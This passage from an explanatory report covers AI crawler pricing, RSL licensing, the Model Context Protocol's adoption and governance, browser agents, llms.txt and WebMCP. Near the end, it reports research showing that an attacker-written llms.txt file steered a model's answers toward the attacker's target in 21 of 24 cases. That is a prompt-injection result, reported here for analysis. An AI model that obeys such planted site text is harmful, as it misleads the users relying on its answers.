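The crawler can then repeat its request with a header that accepts the price. It can also state in its first request the most it will pay, which saves a round trip. If the offer is high enough, the server sends the page and records the charge. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. Operators have to sign their requests with Web Bot Auth, since otherwise anyone could run up a bill in somebody else's name.

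A price per fetch is a poor measure of what a page is worth to an AI company. Suppose a crawler fetches 10,000 pages at one cent each, for $100. If half the pages haven't changed since its last visit, the company has spent $50 on content it already had. An article used in a million answers earns the same cent as an article used in none. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare moved from charging per crawl to paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes the new system, which entered beta on 30 September. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payouts.

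That solves the pricing problem but creates a compliance problem, because the buyer counts its own purchases and a publisher can't see the answers ChatGPT gives each user.

Cloudflare has kept per-request charging for another product, a gateway that lets sites charge agents for pages or tools through the x402 payment protocol. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reports that the gateway was in closed beta that autumn. OpenAI does pay for a related service, hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*).

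### Really Simple Licensing

Pay per crawl tells a crawler the price only when it knocks. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets a site publish its terms in advance. The site adds one line to robots.txt, which points to a licence file written in XML. A shortened example for the wholesaler's growing guides might be:

```
In robots.txt:
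License: ADDRESS-OF-LICENCE-FILE

In the licence file:
<rsl>
  <content url="/guides/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">search</permits>
      <payment type="free"/>
    </license>
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
      <payment type="crawl">
        <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
      </payment>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

This file lets search engines use the guides for free and charges a cent per page for training. A site can instead charge each time an AI answer uses a page, or ask only for attribution. TDMRep's `tdm-policy` field also points to terms, but RSL states them in a form a program can act on.

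The RSL Collective, a nonprofit modelled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians, offers to negotiate collectively for its members. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium, Quora and O'Reilly Media were among the first backers. Fastly agreed to admit only bots that carry a licence. By the time version 1.0 of RSL appeared in December 2025, it had more than 1,500 organisations as backers, with support from Cloudflare and Akamai. When Cloudflare launched its Content Signals, the collective's co-founder Eckart Walther said in a Cloudflare press release (2025) that RSL would complement them by adding licensing and compensation terms.

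No large AI developer had agreed to pay through RSL when it launched, and none appears to have announced such an agreement since. The publishers behind ACAP, the failed 2007 extension of robots.txt, also started by signing up sellers of content. RSL has one advantage over ACAP because network companies can turn away crawlers without a licence. But a developer can also avoid RSL by buying directly from the publishers it cares about. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and call licensing "largely bespoke". Each private deal with a large publisher removes a member whose content would have given developers a reason to deal with the collective. Small sites would gain the most from a common licence because no developer will negotiate with them one by one, but they have the least power to demand it.

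### How blocking changes a crawler's choice

A self-interested operator obeys a signal when the chance of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from disobeying. Suppose each of 100 sites has disallowed pages worth $1,000 to an operator and open pages whose continued use is worth $5,000. Each site has a 5% chance of noticing a violation, and blocks the crawler if it does.

If the sites act separately, the operator gains $1,000 per site by disobeying and loses an expected 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, so it takes the disallowed pages from every site.

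Now let all 100 sites use a network company that blocks an offender from every one of them. The open pages together are worth $500,000. An operator that disobeys at all 100 sites gains $100,000, but the chance that at least one site notices is

```
1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%
```

and the expected loss is about $497,000. The operator now obeys, although no single site has become any better at catching it.

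The result depends on the network company recognising the offender. If the operator uses false names and the company connects them to it less than a fifth of the time, the expected loss falls below $100,000 and disobeying becomes profitable again. The result also depends on the operator wanting access later. If it needs only one copy, and later access is worth $500 a site instead of $5,000, it stands to lose just under $50,000 and takes the pages. Only an immediate refusal works against that operator, because it reduces the gain from disobeying.

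Sites still refuse a small share of requests. Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training enforces canonical content* (2026) found that 8.3% of AI crawlers' requests received a 403 response. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites stopped none of ten test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, and some of those sites may not mind bots. Still, Prince told the New York Times in 2025 that he was "100% confident" Cloudflare could block AI companies, and that holds at most for sites that use such protection.

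Sites that refuse crawlers can also lose visitors. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If that loss is typical, many publishers will refuse only the crawlers that send them no visitors.

### One company as gatekeeper

The pooled penalty works because one company acts for many sites, which also gives that company a lot of power. Cloudflare decides which category a bot belongs to, sets the defaults, writes many sites' robots.txt files and bills the buyers. By its own count, nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers. Between July and September 2026, it announced and then withdrew a rule that could have removed sites from Google's results, while the IETF's AIPREF group was well into its second year of work on a vocabulary.

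Manic (2026) objects in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that the three settings don't let a site set a policy for an individual crawler. A newspaper that has licensed its archive to one AI company and wants to refuse the rest has to turn off the automatic file and write its own.

Newcomers have more reason to worry about default blocking than newspapers do. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare blocks bots by default unless it has verified them, and that losing trusted status across a fifth of the web is "a deterrent with teeth". A start-up building a search engine can be blocked without having done anything wrong, because it needs Cloudflare's approval before it can read many of the pages that Google has indexed for decades.

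Cloudflare answers that customers make the final choice and can change any setting. It has opened up its verification process, in which it asks operators to identify themselves honestly and not to abuse their access. It also argues that the old arrangement favoured incumbents, because sites that wanted search traffic had to let Google train on their pages, and rivals without that bargaining power had a reason to be evasive. Lee and Becker concede that a system built on trusted identities may leave out people who can't safely identify themselves, and suggest privacy-preserving limits on traffic as one alternative.

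The argument about incumbents is fair, though Cloudflare's own September settings allow Googlebot and block the training crawlers of Google's competitors. The argument from customer choice is weaker, because most of the effect comes from site owners who accept the default.

Web Bot Auth would solve part of the problem. Bot operators publish their own keys, so any site can check a signature without asking Cloudflare, and one key works with every network company. But each company still keeps its own list of the signed bots it trusts, so an operator that Cloudflare wrongly rejects can be blocked from a fifth of the web even though it can prove its identity.

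## How the Model Context Protocol was adopted by rival companies

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, in November 2024, and within six months OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all said they would support it. Site owners and AI companies both gain when a tool call works, so they mainly need to pick the same format. A wholesaler, for example, wants agents to check its stock and place orders. The two sides disagree more about crawling because one side's gain is often the other's loss.

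### How an assistant finds and calls a tool

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude or ChatGPT. A server can offer tools, documents for the model to read, and reusable prompts. The wholesaler can run its own server. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. In the MCP documentation's example, a code editor creates one client for an error-tracking service and another for the files on the user's computer.

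Suppose a restaurant manager asks an assistant whether the wholesaler has plum tomatoes for Friday. The client first asks the server which tools it has. In shortened form:

```
Request:
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/list

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}

Reply:
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"tools": [
  {"name": "check_stock",
   "description": "Crates of a product free on a given day",
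   "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
     "properties": {"product": {"type": "string"},
                    "day": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["product", "day"]}}]}}
```

The host passes this list to the AI model. The model picks `check_stock` from its description and fills in the two inputs, and the client sends the call:

```
Request:
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
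Mcp-Name: check_stock

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "check_stock",
   "arguments": {"product": "plum tomatoes", "day": "2026-12-11"}}}

Reply:
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {"content": [
  {"type": "text", "text": "14 crates"}]}}
```

The host gives the result back to the model, which answers the manager. Nobody had to write code for this particular pair of assistant and wholesaler. The tool's description, in ordinary English, replaces the manual that a programmer would have read, so the arrangement works only if the model is good at choosing tools. (WebMCP, a separate proposal, would let an ordinary web page offer tools in a similar way.)

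### What a shared protocol saves, and for whom

Connecting 5 assistants to 100 services takes 500 separate connections, but a shared protocol reduces this to 105 programs, one for each assistant and one for each service.

The protocol helps some assistants more than others. A sixth assistant would need 100 new connections without the protocol and one with it. The most popular assistant gains least, because many services would have built a connection for it anyway, and the protocol gives its competitors access to those same services.

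ChatGPT was the most popular assistant, so OpenAI had the most reason to refuse to adopt MCP. But suppose that 40 of 100 services already had MCP servers when OpenAI was deciding. It could reach all 40 by writing one client. If it promoted its own format instead, 40 companies would each have to write a second server, and some wouldn't. OpenAI could also keep offering its own tools alongside MCP, so it gave up little by supporting the protocol.

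The arithmetic is only a count of connections, which differ a lot in the work they take. Many services already have an API, an interface through which other programs can call them. In a survey of nearly 100 technical leaders cited in Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*, 58% of those who build with MCP were writing wrappers around existing APIs. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) adds that for a task a company repeats all day, ordinary code might be more efficient than a model that chooses its tools each time.

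### From Anthropic's project to common support

David Soria Parra pitched the idea for the Model Context Protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the two spent a few months building it at Anthropic, according to the project's second-anniversary post in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP as open source |
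| March 2025 | OpenAI adds MCP to its toolkit for building agents |
| April 2025 | Google says Gemini will support MCP |
| May 2025 | Microsoft announces MCP support in Windows 11 |
| July 2025 | The project sets up a formal process for proposing changes |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT gets MCP support in a developer mode |
| December 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) |
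| July 2026 | The maintainers publish an incompatible new version |
| October 2026 | The AAIF reaches 305 members |

OpenAI adopted MCP gradually. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, it added support to its agent toolkit in March, to two of its developer interfaces in May and August, and later to ChatGPT. OpenAI could have stopped after any of these steps without losing much.

Most published figures on MCP's growth are download counts for its SDKs (software development kits), the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. By MCP's second anniversary in November, total downloads had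 passed 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the second year.

Downloads can overstate or understate use. A team whose automated tests reinstall the SDK after every code change, 50 times a day, adds 1,000 downloads in 20 working days without serving any users. A server installed once may handle a million calls. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, gave a more direct measure in the July announcement when it said that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This one company's figure may not be typical, because its customers are programmers, who adopted agents early.

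The number of MCP servers varies by registry. Agnost AI reported nearly 2,000 entries in the project's official registry in November 2025, when PulseMCP, an independent directory, listed more than 6,490. SerpApi's *The State of MCP* found between 9,400 and more than 17,000 in the first half of 2026, depending on the registry. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 950 in July. These counts don't measure how many of the servers are used.

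### Which explanation fits the dates?

People credit MCP's success to its head start, its simplicity, its open licence, OpenAI's endorsement or its neutral governance. OpenAI's earlier attempt at the same job had a head start, a simple design and the support of a second large company, but it failed. In March 2023, 20 months before MCP, OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT, which developers could make by describing an existing API. Microsoft said that May that it would use the same format, but OpenAI closed plugins down about a year after launch.

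By late 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, models had become much better at using tools, which is probably an underrated reason for the protocol's success. Anthropic also had a far smaller audience than OpenAI, so a service that built an MCP server was less likely to be helping a dominant platform. OpenAI was a rival of Anthropic when it endorsed MCP in 2025, whereas Microsoft, which endorsed OpenAI's plugin standard in 2023, was a major investor in OpenAI.

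Simplicity and the head start explain the first few months of adoption fairly well. Den Delimarsky, then a Microsoft engineer, recalls in GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* that the idea "just clicked", and engineers from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI began contributing within weeks. They took it up while it was still incomplete. Its rules for logging in to a remote service came only with the second version, dated 26 March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Protocol Versions*).

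The open licence let OpenAI adopt MCP without a competitor's permission. But nearly every agent protocol has an open licence, including many that hardly anyone uses, so the licence can't explain why MCP was adopted more widely.

OpenAI endorsed the protocol after developers had started building with it and before the other large companies committed. Moure and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google announced support when faced with rapid adoption by outside developers. Google followed OpenAI by about two weeks, which looks like the bandwagon in Farrell and Saloner's model, and like the laboratory players who hesitated to move first but joined once somebody had. But Google had seen the same growing stock of servers as OpenAI and might have joined anyway.

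All three rivals had committed to MCP at least six months before the AAIF existed, so neutral governance cannot explain their decisions. In November 2025, two weeks before the donation, the project's first-anniversary post already described MCP as the "de-facto standard".

Download growth slowed after the donation, even though nine in ten downloads came after the protocol's first anniversary. SerpApi puts monthly downloads at about 2 million at launch, and Anthropic's figures imply about 100 million at the end of 2025, a fiftyfold rise in 13 months. At that pace, they would have grown about eightfold between then and late July 2026, but they grew four- or fivefold. Growth usually slows as a project gets larger, so the foundation may still have helped, but its effect isn't visible in the downloads.

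Anthropic's donation of MCP may have done more to keep rivals using the protocol than to attract them. By late 2025, rivals had built MCP into their main products while Anthropic still owned the project, so they had good reason to want a guarantee that the owner wouldn't change the terms.

### How the foundation runs

The Linux Foundation announced the AAIF on 9 December 2025 with three founding projects: MCP, the coding agent goose from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation (2025)). The Stack reports that AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid $350,000 for the top tier of membership.

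By 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members. Recent additions include Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation, with Mozilla and NIST, the US standards agency, joining as associates. Membership shows that an organisation wants to be involved in the foundation's work, but doesn't commit it to using MCP.

The money does not buy a vote on the specification. Proposals go through working groups to the core maintainers, a small group of engineers from several companies who decide what enters each release but do not own the protocol. The maintainers also publish priority areas, and proposals outside them wait longer.

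Since November the project has followed a fixed schedule of two releases a year, in March and September. A proposal that isn't ready waits for the next release. Simcoe found that commercial interest added about eight months to a typical IETF standard in the 1990s. A fixed date prevents that kind of delay to the whole specification, but a company can still try to block a single proposal by making it miss the deadline.

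### What changed in July 2026

Under the earlier versions, a client opened a connection by identifying itself, and the server could reply with a session number that the client had to repeat in every later message. This worked poorly for busy services. Say the wholesaler runs three identical machines to handle traffic. If the first issues the session number and the second receives the next message, the call fails because the second has no record of the session. The wholesaler has to either route each client to the same machine every time or make all three share a record of every session.

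The version of 28 July 2026 drops the introduction and the session. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's name and abilities, so any machine can answer it. A header also carries the tool's name, as in the example above, so an intermediary such as Cloudflare can admit, limit or charge for calls to particular tools without opening the message.

A service can still keep information between calls. The wholesaler's `create_basket` tool might return a basket number, which the model then passes to `add_item`. If a tool needs an answer partway through a call, such as approval for a charge, the server returns the question and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

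The new version also formalises extensions, which are optional features with their own version numbers. The two official extensions at its launch were MCP Apps, which lets a server show an interactive panel inside the conversation, and Tasks, for long-running jobs. When the maintainers published a release candidate in May, they called it the largest revision since the protocol's launch and promised that incompatible changes would be rare from then on (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They must now wait at least twelve months after marking a feature as outdated before removing it.

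### Could MCP split from within?

A protocol can win against all its rivals and still break up into versions that don't work together. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) sets out what happens when the two generations meet:

| | Server: new only | Server: old only | Server: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client: new only** | Works | Fails | Works |
| **Client: old only** | Fails | Works | Works |
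| **Client: both** | Works | Works | Works |

In the earlier example of 5 assistants and 100 services, imagine that 30 services have moved to the new version and dropped the old one. An assistant that supports only the new version reaches those 30, one that supports only the old version reaches the other 70, and one that supports both reaches all 100. The five companies that make the assistants can therefore keep every service reachable by supporting both versions, whichever one each service uses. The official SDKs already do most of the extra work. The Python client, for example, tries the new version and falls back to the old one if the server returns an error (Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*).

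The version split is likely to be temporary, but it still causes problems. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes the work it created for the advertising industry. Users of old clients that nobody updates are most at risk, since those clients can't switch to the new version by themselves.

Extensions are a more lasting risk because they are optional by design. If only one side supports an extension, that side must fall back on the core protocol or refuse the request with an error. For example, under a draft extension for sending files, if a client hasn't declared support, the server should leave out the file tool or offer an alternative, such as one that accepts the URL of a file already online. A user would then find that the same service can do less in one assistant than in another, even though both assistants follow the protocol.

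In October 2025 OpenAI released its Apps SDK, which lets other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) recounts that the apps used ordinary MCP servers but relied on client features that OpenAI had poorly documented and hadn't meant for other products. Engineers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source project MCP-UI then wrote a common design, which became MCP Apps. Developers can now build one interface that works in ChatGPT, Claude and other hosts.

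OpenAI had a reason to agree to a common standard, since developers who have to write two versions of an app may write neither, and no host had enough of the market to impose its own. These incentives could change. The experiments on competing platforms suggest that people leave a common standard when someone can gain by being the only one on a different standard, so the pressure to diverge should be greatest for extensions that bring in money directly.

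The core protocol lets a tool return its answer both as text and as structured data, but the server's developer can't tell which one a given client will show the model. Suppose the wholesaler returns the text "14 crates, 3 reserved" together with the data `{"crates": 14}`. An assistant that reads the text would order up to 11 crates, and one that reads the data might order 14. Both assistants conform to the specification. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November says this has produced "diverging implementations" and plans a redesign of tool results. It also leaves open what an extension requires of each side.

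The maintainers have one good defence against drift, a shared test suite. A proposal that changes the standard can't become final until the suite covers it, and official SDKs must pass its tests to reach the top tier. Most developers use these SDKs, so in practice the tested code determines many details that the specification leaves vague.

### Open protocols and monopoly

Moure and colleagues make the best-known case that MCP will keep the AI market competitive. They argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies are trying to keep customers through context, meaning the files, messages and preferences that make an assistant useful to a particular person. A user whose email, calendar and documents connect through MCP can reconnect them to another assistant. A small company can build an assistant without first persuading hundreds of services to support it.

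They concede that open protocols don't guarantee competition. Email and the web also run on open protocols, and Google still came to dominate both email and browsers with better and more tightly connected products. MCP might even strengthen the largest chatbots by giving them more tools. Services also choose what to expose through MCP, and Slack, for example, has restricted outside access to its data. Assistants don't share what they learn with each other either. When they wrote in August 2025, ChatGPT gave outside developers no access to the memories it had stored about a user, even with the user's consent.

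They therefore want regulators to supplement the protocol by requiring large platforms to open their data to apps that users authorise, as European rules did with banks, and by making assistants' memories portable. MCP helps by making a user's connections easier to move, but someone who has used one assistant for two years would probably lose more by giving up its memory than its connections.

The later Social Science Research Council article describes a concern, reported by TechCrunch, that after the donation one company's implementation could become the default because it ships fastest or has the most users. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, replied that this would not necessarily be bad. He cited Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines, and said that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control".

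The article responds with the example of Android. Anyone may use Android's open-source code, but phone makers who wanted Google's app store also had to install Google's search and browser, and the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over such terms in 2018. Google didn't need to control the open code because it controlled the products people wanted to use with it. Android also became popular on its merits, but Zemlin's reply is about how a product becomes dominant and doesn't address what a company can do once it is dominant.

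For MCP, the article points to agents that run on an AI company's own servers. When OpenAI hosts the whole agent, its own search tool runs close by, while a call to someone else's MCP server must leave OpenAI's network. If the delay is long enough for users to notice, developers will prefer OpenAI's tools even though every message follows the open specification. The article suggests letting developers run their MCP servers in the same cloud as the agent, which the large providers did not allow at the time.

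A year later, no single company's implementation had become the default, and the history of MCP Apps also supports Zemlin's position. The directories deserve more attention than they get, because a wholesaler's server can conform fully to the protocol and still be hard to find if ChatGPT or Claude doesn't list it. The foundation's maintainers have no say over those listings.

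## Agents that use ordinary web pages

An AI agent that can read and click pages made for people can check stock and order tomatoes on a wholesaler's website, even if the wholesaler doesn't support an agent protocol such as MCP.

### How an agent reads and clicks a page

Some browser agents are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet. Others, such as the open-source Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. Both kinds of agent work from text, pictures or a mixture of the two, as *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains.

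The text comes from the page's structure. A browser keeps an internal tree of everything on the page, called the DOM, and a shorter accessibility tree for screen readers, which gives the role and label of each button, link and field. The harness, meaning the code around the AI model, numbers these elements and sends the list to the model. For the wholesaler's page, part of the list might be:

```
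[41] textbox "Search products"
[42] link "Plum tomatoes, 6 kg crate"
[43] combobox "Delivery day"
[44] button "Add to basket"
```

The model outputs `click [44]`, and the harness clicks that button. The page changes, the harness sends a new list, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

An agent that works from screenshots replies with a position on the screen, such as 812 pixels across and 431 down. Claude's and Gemini's computer-use tools work this way, according to *WebFovea* (2026), a paper on clicks that go wrong even though the model made the right decision. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent using screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that the page's structure would have listed from the start. But the accessibility tree often leaves out information needed to arrange a slide or read a chart.

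### Success, cost and speed

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on 91 tasks in four simulated online shops, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a checkout. One agent used the shops' ordinary pages through the accessibility tree. Another called each shop's MCP server, which had its own function names and result formats. A third used NLWeb, which adds a standard way to ask a site questions in plain English and get answers in a common vocabulary. The last searched an index of pages crawled in advance. The figures are averages over four models from 2025.

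| How the agent reached the shops | Tasks completed exactly | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 57% | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP | 62% | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | $0.10 | 53 s |
| Search index | 68% | $0.10 | 50 s |

The agent that used ordinary pages was slow and expensive because it took an average of 23 steps per task, and the model had to read a page at each step. It completed every basket and checkout task with GPT-4.1 but only 67% with GPT-5, which completed 93% with each of the other interfaces.

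Steiner and colleagues wrote tools for everything their agents had to do, but real MCP servers often have gaps. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those gaps matter, using unmodified public MCP servers and 729 tasks on three business platforms (ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext). It compared an MCP agent with a browser agent and an agent that wrote its own code to call each platform's API.

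| Model | MCP server | Browser | Own code and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The dollar figures are averages over all tasks, including failures, so they understate what MCP costs per completed task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, dividing cost by success rate gives $0.77 per completed task for the API agent, $1.55 for the MCP agent and $4.56 for the browser agent.

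The MCP agents failed mostly because they lacked the right tool. One agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. The breadth of the tools mattered more than their number. The MCP agents completed less than a fifth of the tasks on ServiceNow, with 83 narrow tools, but more than half on ERPNext, with seven general ones. When the researchers gave the model a single general tool for calling the API, it recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The result therefore reflects weaknesses in existing MCP servers rather than in the protocol, as Bechard and colleagues say.

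The browser and the API also suit different tasks. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 tasks through the API that it couldn't complete in the browser, and 51 in the browser that it couldn't complete through the API. For example, acting as another user takes two clicks on the page, but no agent worked out how to do it through the API. An agent that always chose the better route would have completed 89.1% of tasks, compared with about 73% using either one alone.

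These tasks are short. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and another model long tasks, in which they had to find information on the web and turn it into documents, spreadsheets and slides. Almost none of the attempts fully succeeded, although a person had completed every task. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but ordering from a wholesaler is much closer to the short tasks.

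### llms.txt

Since an agent pays to read every page, a site owner can try to save it some reading. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024 for this purpose. It is a short text file, usually at the top level of a site, that summarises the site and links to its most useful pages:

```
# Riverside Wholesale
> Fresh vegetables for restaurants, delivered daily.

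## Ordering
- [Catalogue](ADDRESS): products and current prices
- [Delivery](ADDRESS): order deadlines by area

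## Optional
- [Growing guides](ADDRESS): background reading
```

Despite its name, llms.txt has nothing to do with the permissions in robots.txt, but many site owners confuse the two. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that over a tenth of successful responses to its requests for llms.txt or its longer version, llms-full.txt, were copies of the site's robots.txt. It also found that 6.6% of the llms.txt files it analysed contained rules about rate limits, copyright or AI use, though writing "no training" there does not opt a publisher out of anything.

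Estimates of adoption vary widely with the sample. Originality.ai, which monitors more than 3 million sites, counted 4,088 files in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026, or about 1.2% of the sites, PPC Land reports. Common Crawl found the file on 11.7% of a large random sample of sites it could reach. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) reports a share of 28% among 137,210 domains that use analytics software from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Linehan treats this as an upper bound because Ahrefs's customers focus more on search than most site owners do.

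Linehan found that 97% of the roughly 38,000 llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. Named AI bots made about 4,300 requests that month, more than half of them from agents and the services that support them. Bots that fetch pages to answer questions in AI search made 233. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file from a site that didn't have one, so the bots don't routinely look for the file. Some requests from unidentified programs may have come from AI companies, but those programs made only 15% of the requests, too few to change these results much.

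*Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. Fifteen AI tools were each asked three times to open a particular page, and none of them requested llms.txt. Google's teams have given different advice about the file. In late May, Google's search guidance told site owners they didn't need it, and days later the Chrome team added a check for it to an auditing tool. Google's John Mueller then called it a "temporary crutch" that might save coding tools some tokens when they read software documentation. The logs fit that view fairly well, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requested the file more often than any AI search bot did.

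ACAP's publishers gave up on a format that search engines didn't read, but llms.txt keeps spreading without readers because it takes site owners almost no work. Software generated about two thirds of the files Common Crawl analysed. The website builder Wix alone produced 41%, and nearly every Wix file contains a line pointing agents to an MCP service. Shopify also creates the file for its shops by default, according to *llms.txt.liquid*. Most of the growth reflects decisions by a few software companies, so the number of files is a poor measure of demand. For agents, the most useful part of many files may be the link to a service that uses a different protocol, MCP.

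AI companies also have a reason not to trust llms.txt files. Qian and colleagues gave a model 24 tasks along with ordinary evidence about the relevant sites, and in one version they added an llms.txt file of the kind an attacker might write. The model's answer adopted the attacker's target in 21 of the 24 cases. When they gave the model only the file's links, without its prose, no answer is known to have adopted the target. Most of the team work at Google, which ignores llms.txt in search rankings, but any company whose agent read the file would face this problem.

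### WebMCP

WebMCP goes further than llms.txt and lets a site's owner offer an agent actions to take. The site's developer adds a few lines of JavaScript to a page, and the browser then makes the page's functions available as tools. The wholesaler could register its stock check like this:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "check_stock",
  description: "Crates of a product free on a given day",
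  inputSchema: { type: "object",
                 properties: { product: { type: "string" },
                               day: { type: "string" } } },
  execute: async ({ product, day }) => lookUpStock(product, day)
});
```

When a customer has the page open, the browser gives the agent a list of these tools. The agent picks one and fills in the inputs, and the browser runs the page's own function and returns the result. The tools have the same form as MCP tools but run in the customer's browser instead of on a separate server, so they use the customer's existing login and the customer can watch what happens. With an MCP server, the wholesaler would have to write the login and the basket a second time.

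The visible page is probably an important attraction of WebMCP for shops. An agent that uses WebMCP works on a page the customer can see, while one that calls an MCP server may never show the customer the shop's offers or advertising. But somebody has to open the page before the agent can use WebMCP, so it does not help an agent decide which of 50 wholesalers to visit.

Google and Microsoft engineers wrote the WebMCP specification in a W3C community group. In September 2026 OpenAI ran a competition for sites that adopted it, with partners including Google Chrome, Cloudflare and Shopify (Nabors, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, 2026). ChatGPT's built-in browser supports WebMCP, and Chrome offers it through an origin trial, which lets registered sites turn on an experimental feature for their real visitors. Nabors complained that Microsoft had hidden the feature behind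 a setting in its Edge browser. By December Edge also had an origin trial, starting with version 159 (Microsoft, *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP*, 2026).

WebMCP is still a community group draft and is not on the W3C's standards track. The group decided in May 2026 to ask the W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups for early review. The design has changed several times this year, and developers who built on the March version had to change their code when browser functions moved or disappeared. The W3C requires a second independent implementation for a Recommendation, and support from both Chrome and Edge is weaker evidence of one than it looks because the two browsers share most of their code.

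Microsoft advises developers to keep a page's normal buttons working, so that the site also works without WebMCP or an agent. WebMCP does not stop agents from using those buttons instead of its tools. A site can therefore adopt WebMCP and still work for agents that ignore it.

### Cheap translation, weak incentives

AI models are the most flexible converters so far. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the agents that wrote their own code had no tools designed for them. They read the API's replies, tried addresses until one worked, and learned the API's field names. When the researchers let an agent keep notes, its average cost per task on ServiceNow fell by 44%, because it no longer had to rediscover how the system worked. Some conversion doesn't need a model at run time. *DADL* (2026) cites AutoMCP, a program that builds MCP servers from formal descriptions of APIs and had a success rate of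 76% at first and 94.2% after automatic repairs.

The shopping experiment gives a rough measure of how much a common format still matters when models can translate between formats. The four shops' MCP servers used different function names and result formats, while their NLWeb versions all answered in the same vocabulary. Agents completed 62% of tasks with the differing formats and 64% with the common one, but the differing formats cost almost three times as much per task. In the tipping model, a good converter weakens the pull towards one standard. These figures suggest that models already convert fairly well for shopping searches, though doing so is expensive.

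So supporting another format has become cheap, and an AI company can accept whatever a shop happens to offer. But the same ability makes any format less worth adopting. Suppose that agents try to place 10,000 orders a year with the wholesaler, that each completed order earns it $5, and that tools made for agents would let them complete 90% of orders. If agents can't use the website, the tools are worth

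```
10,000 × 0.90 × $5 = $45,000 a year
```

If agents can already complete 72% of orders through ordinary pages, the tools only add the difference:

```
10,000 × (0.90 − 0.72) × $5 = $9,000 a year
```

If the tools cost $10,000 a year, a wholesaler would build them in the first situation but not in the second. The extra value shrinks further as browser agents improve.

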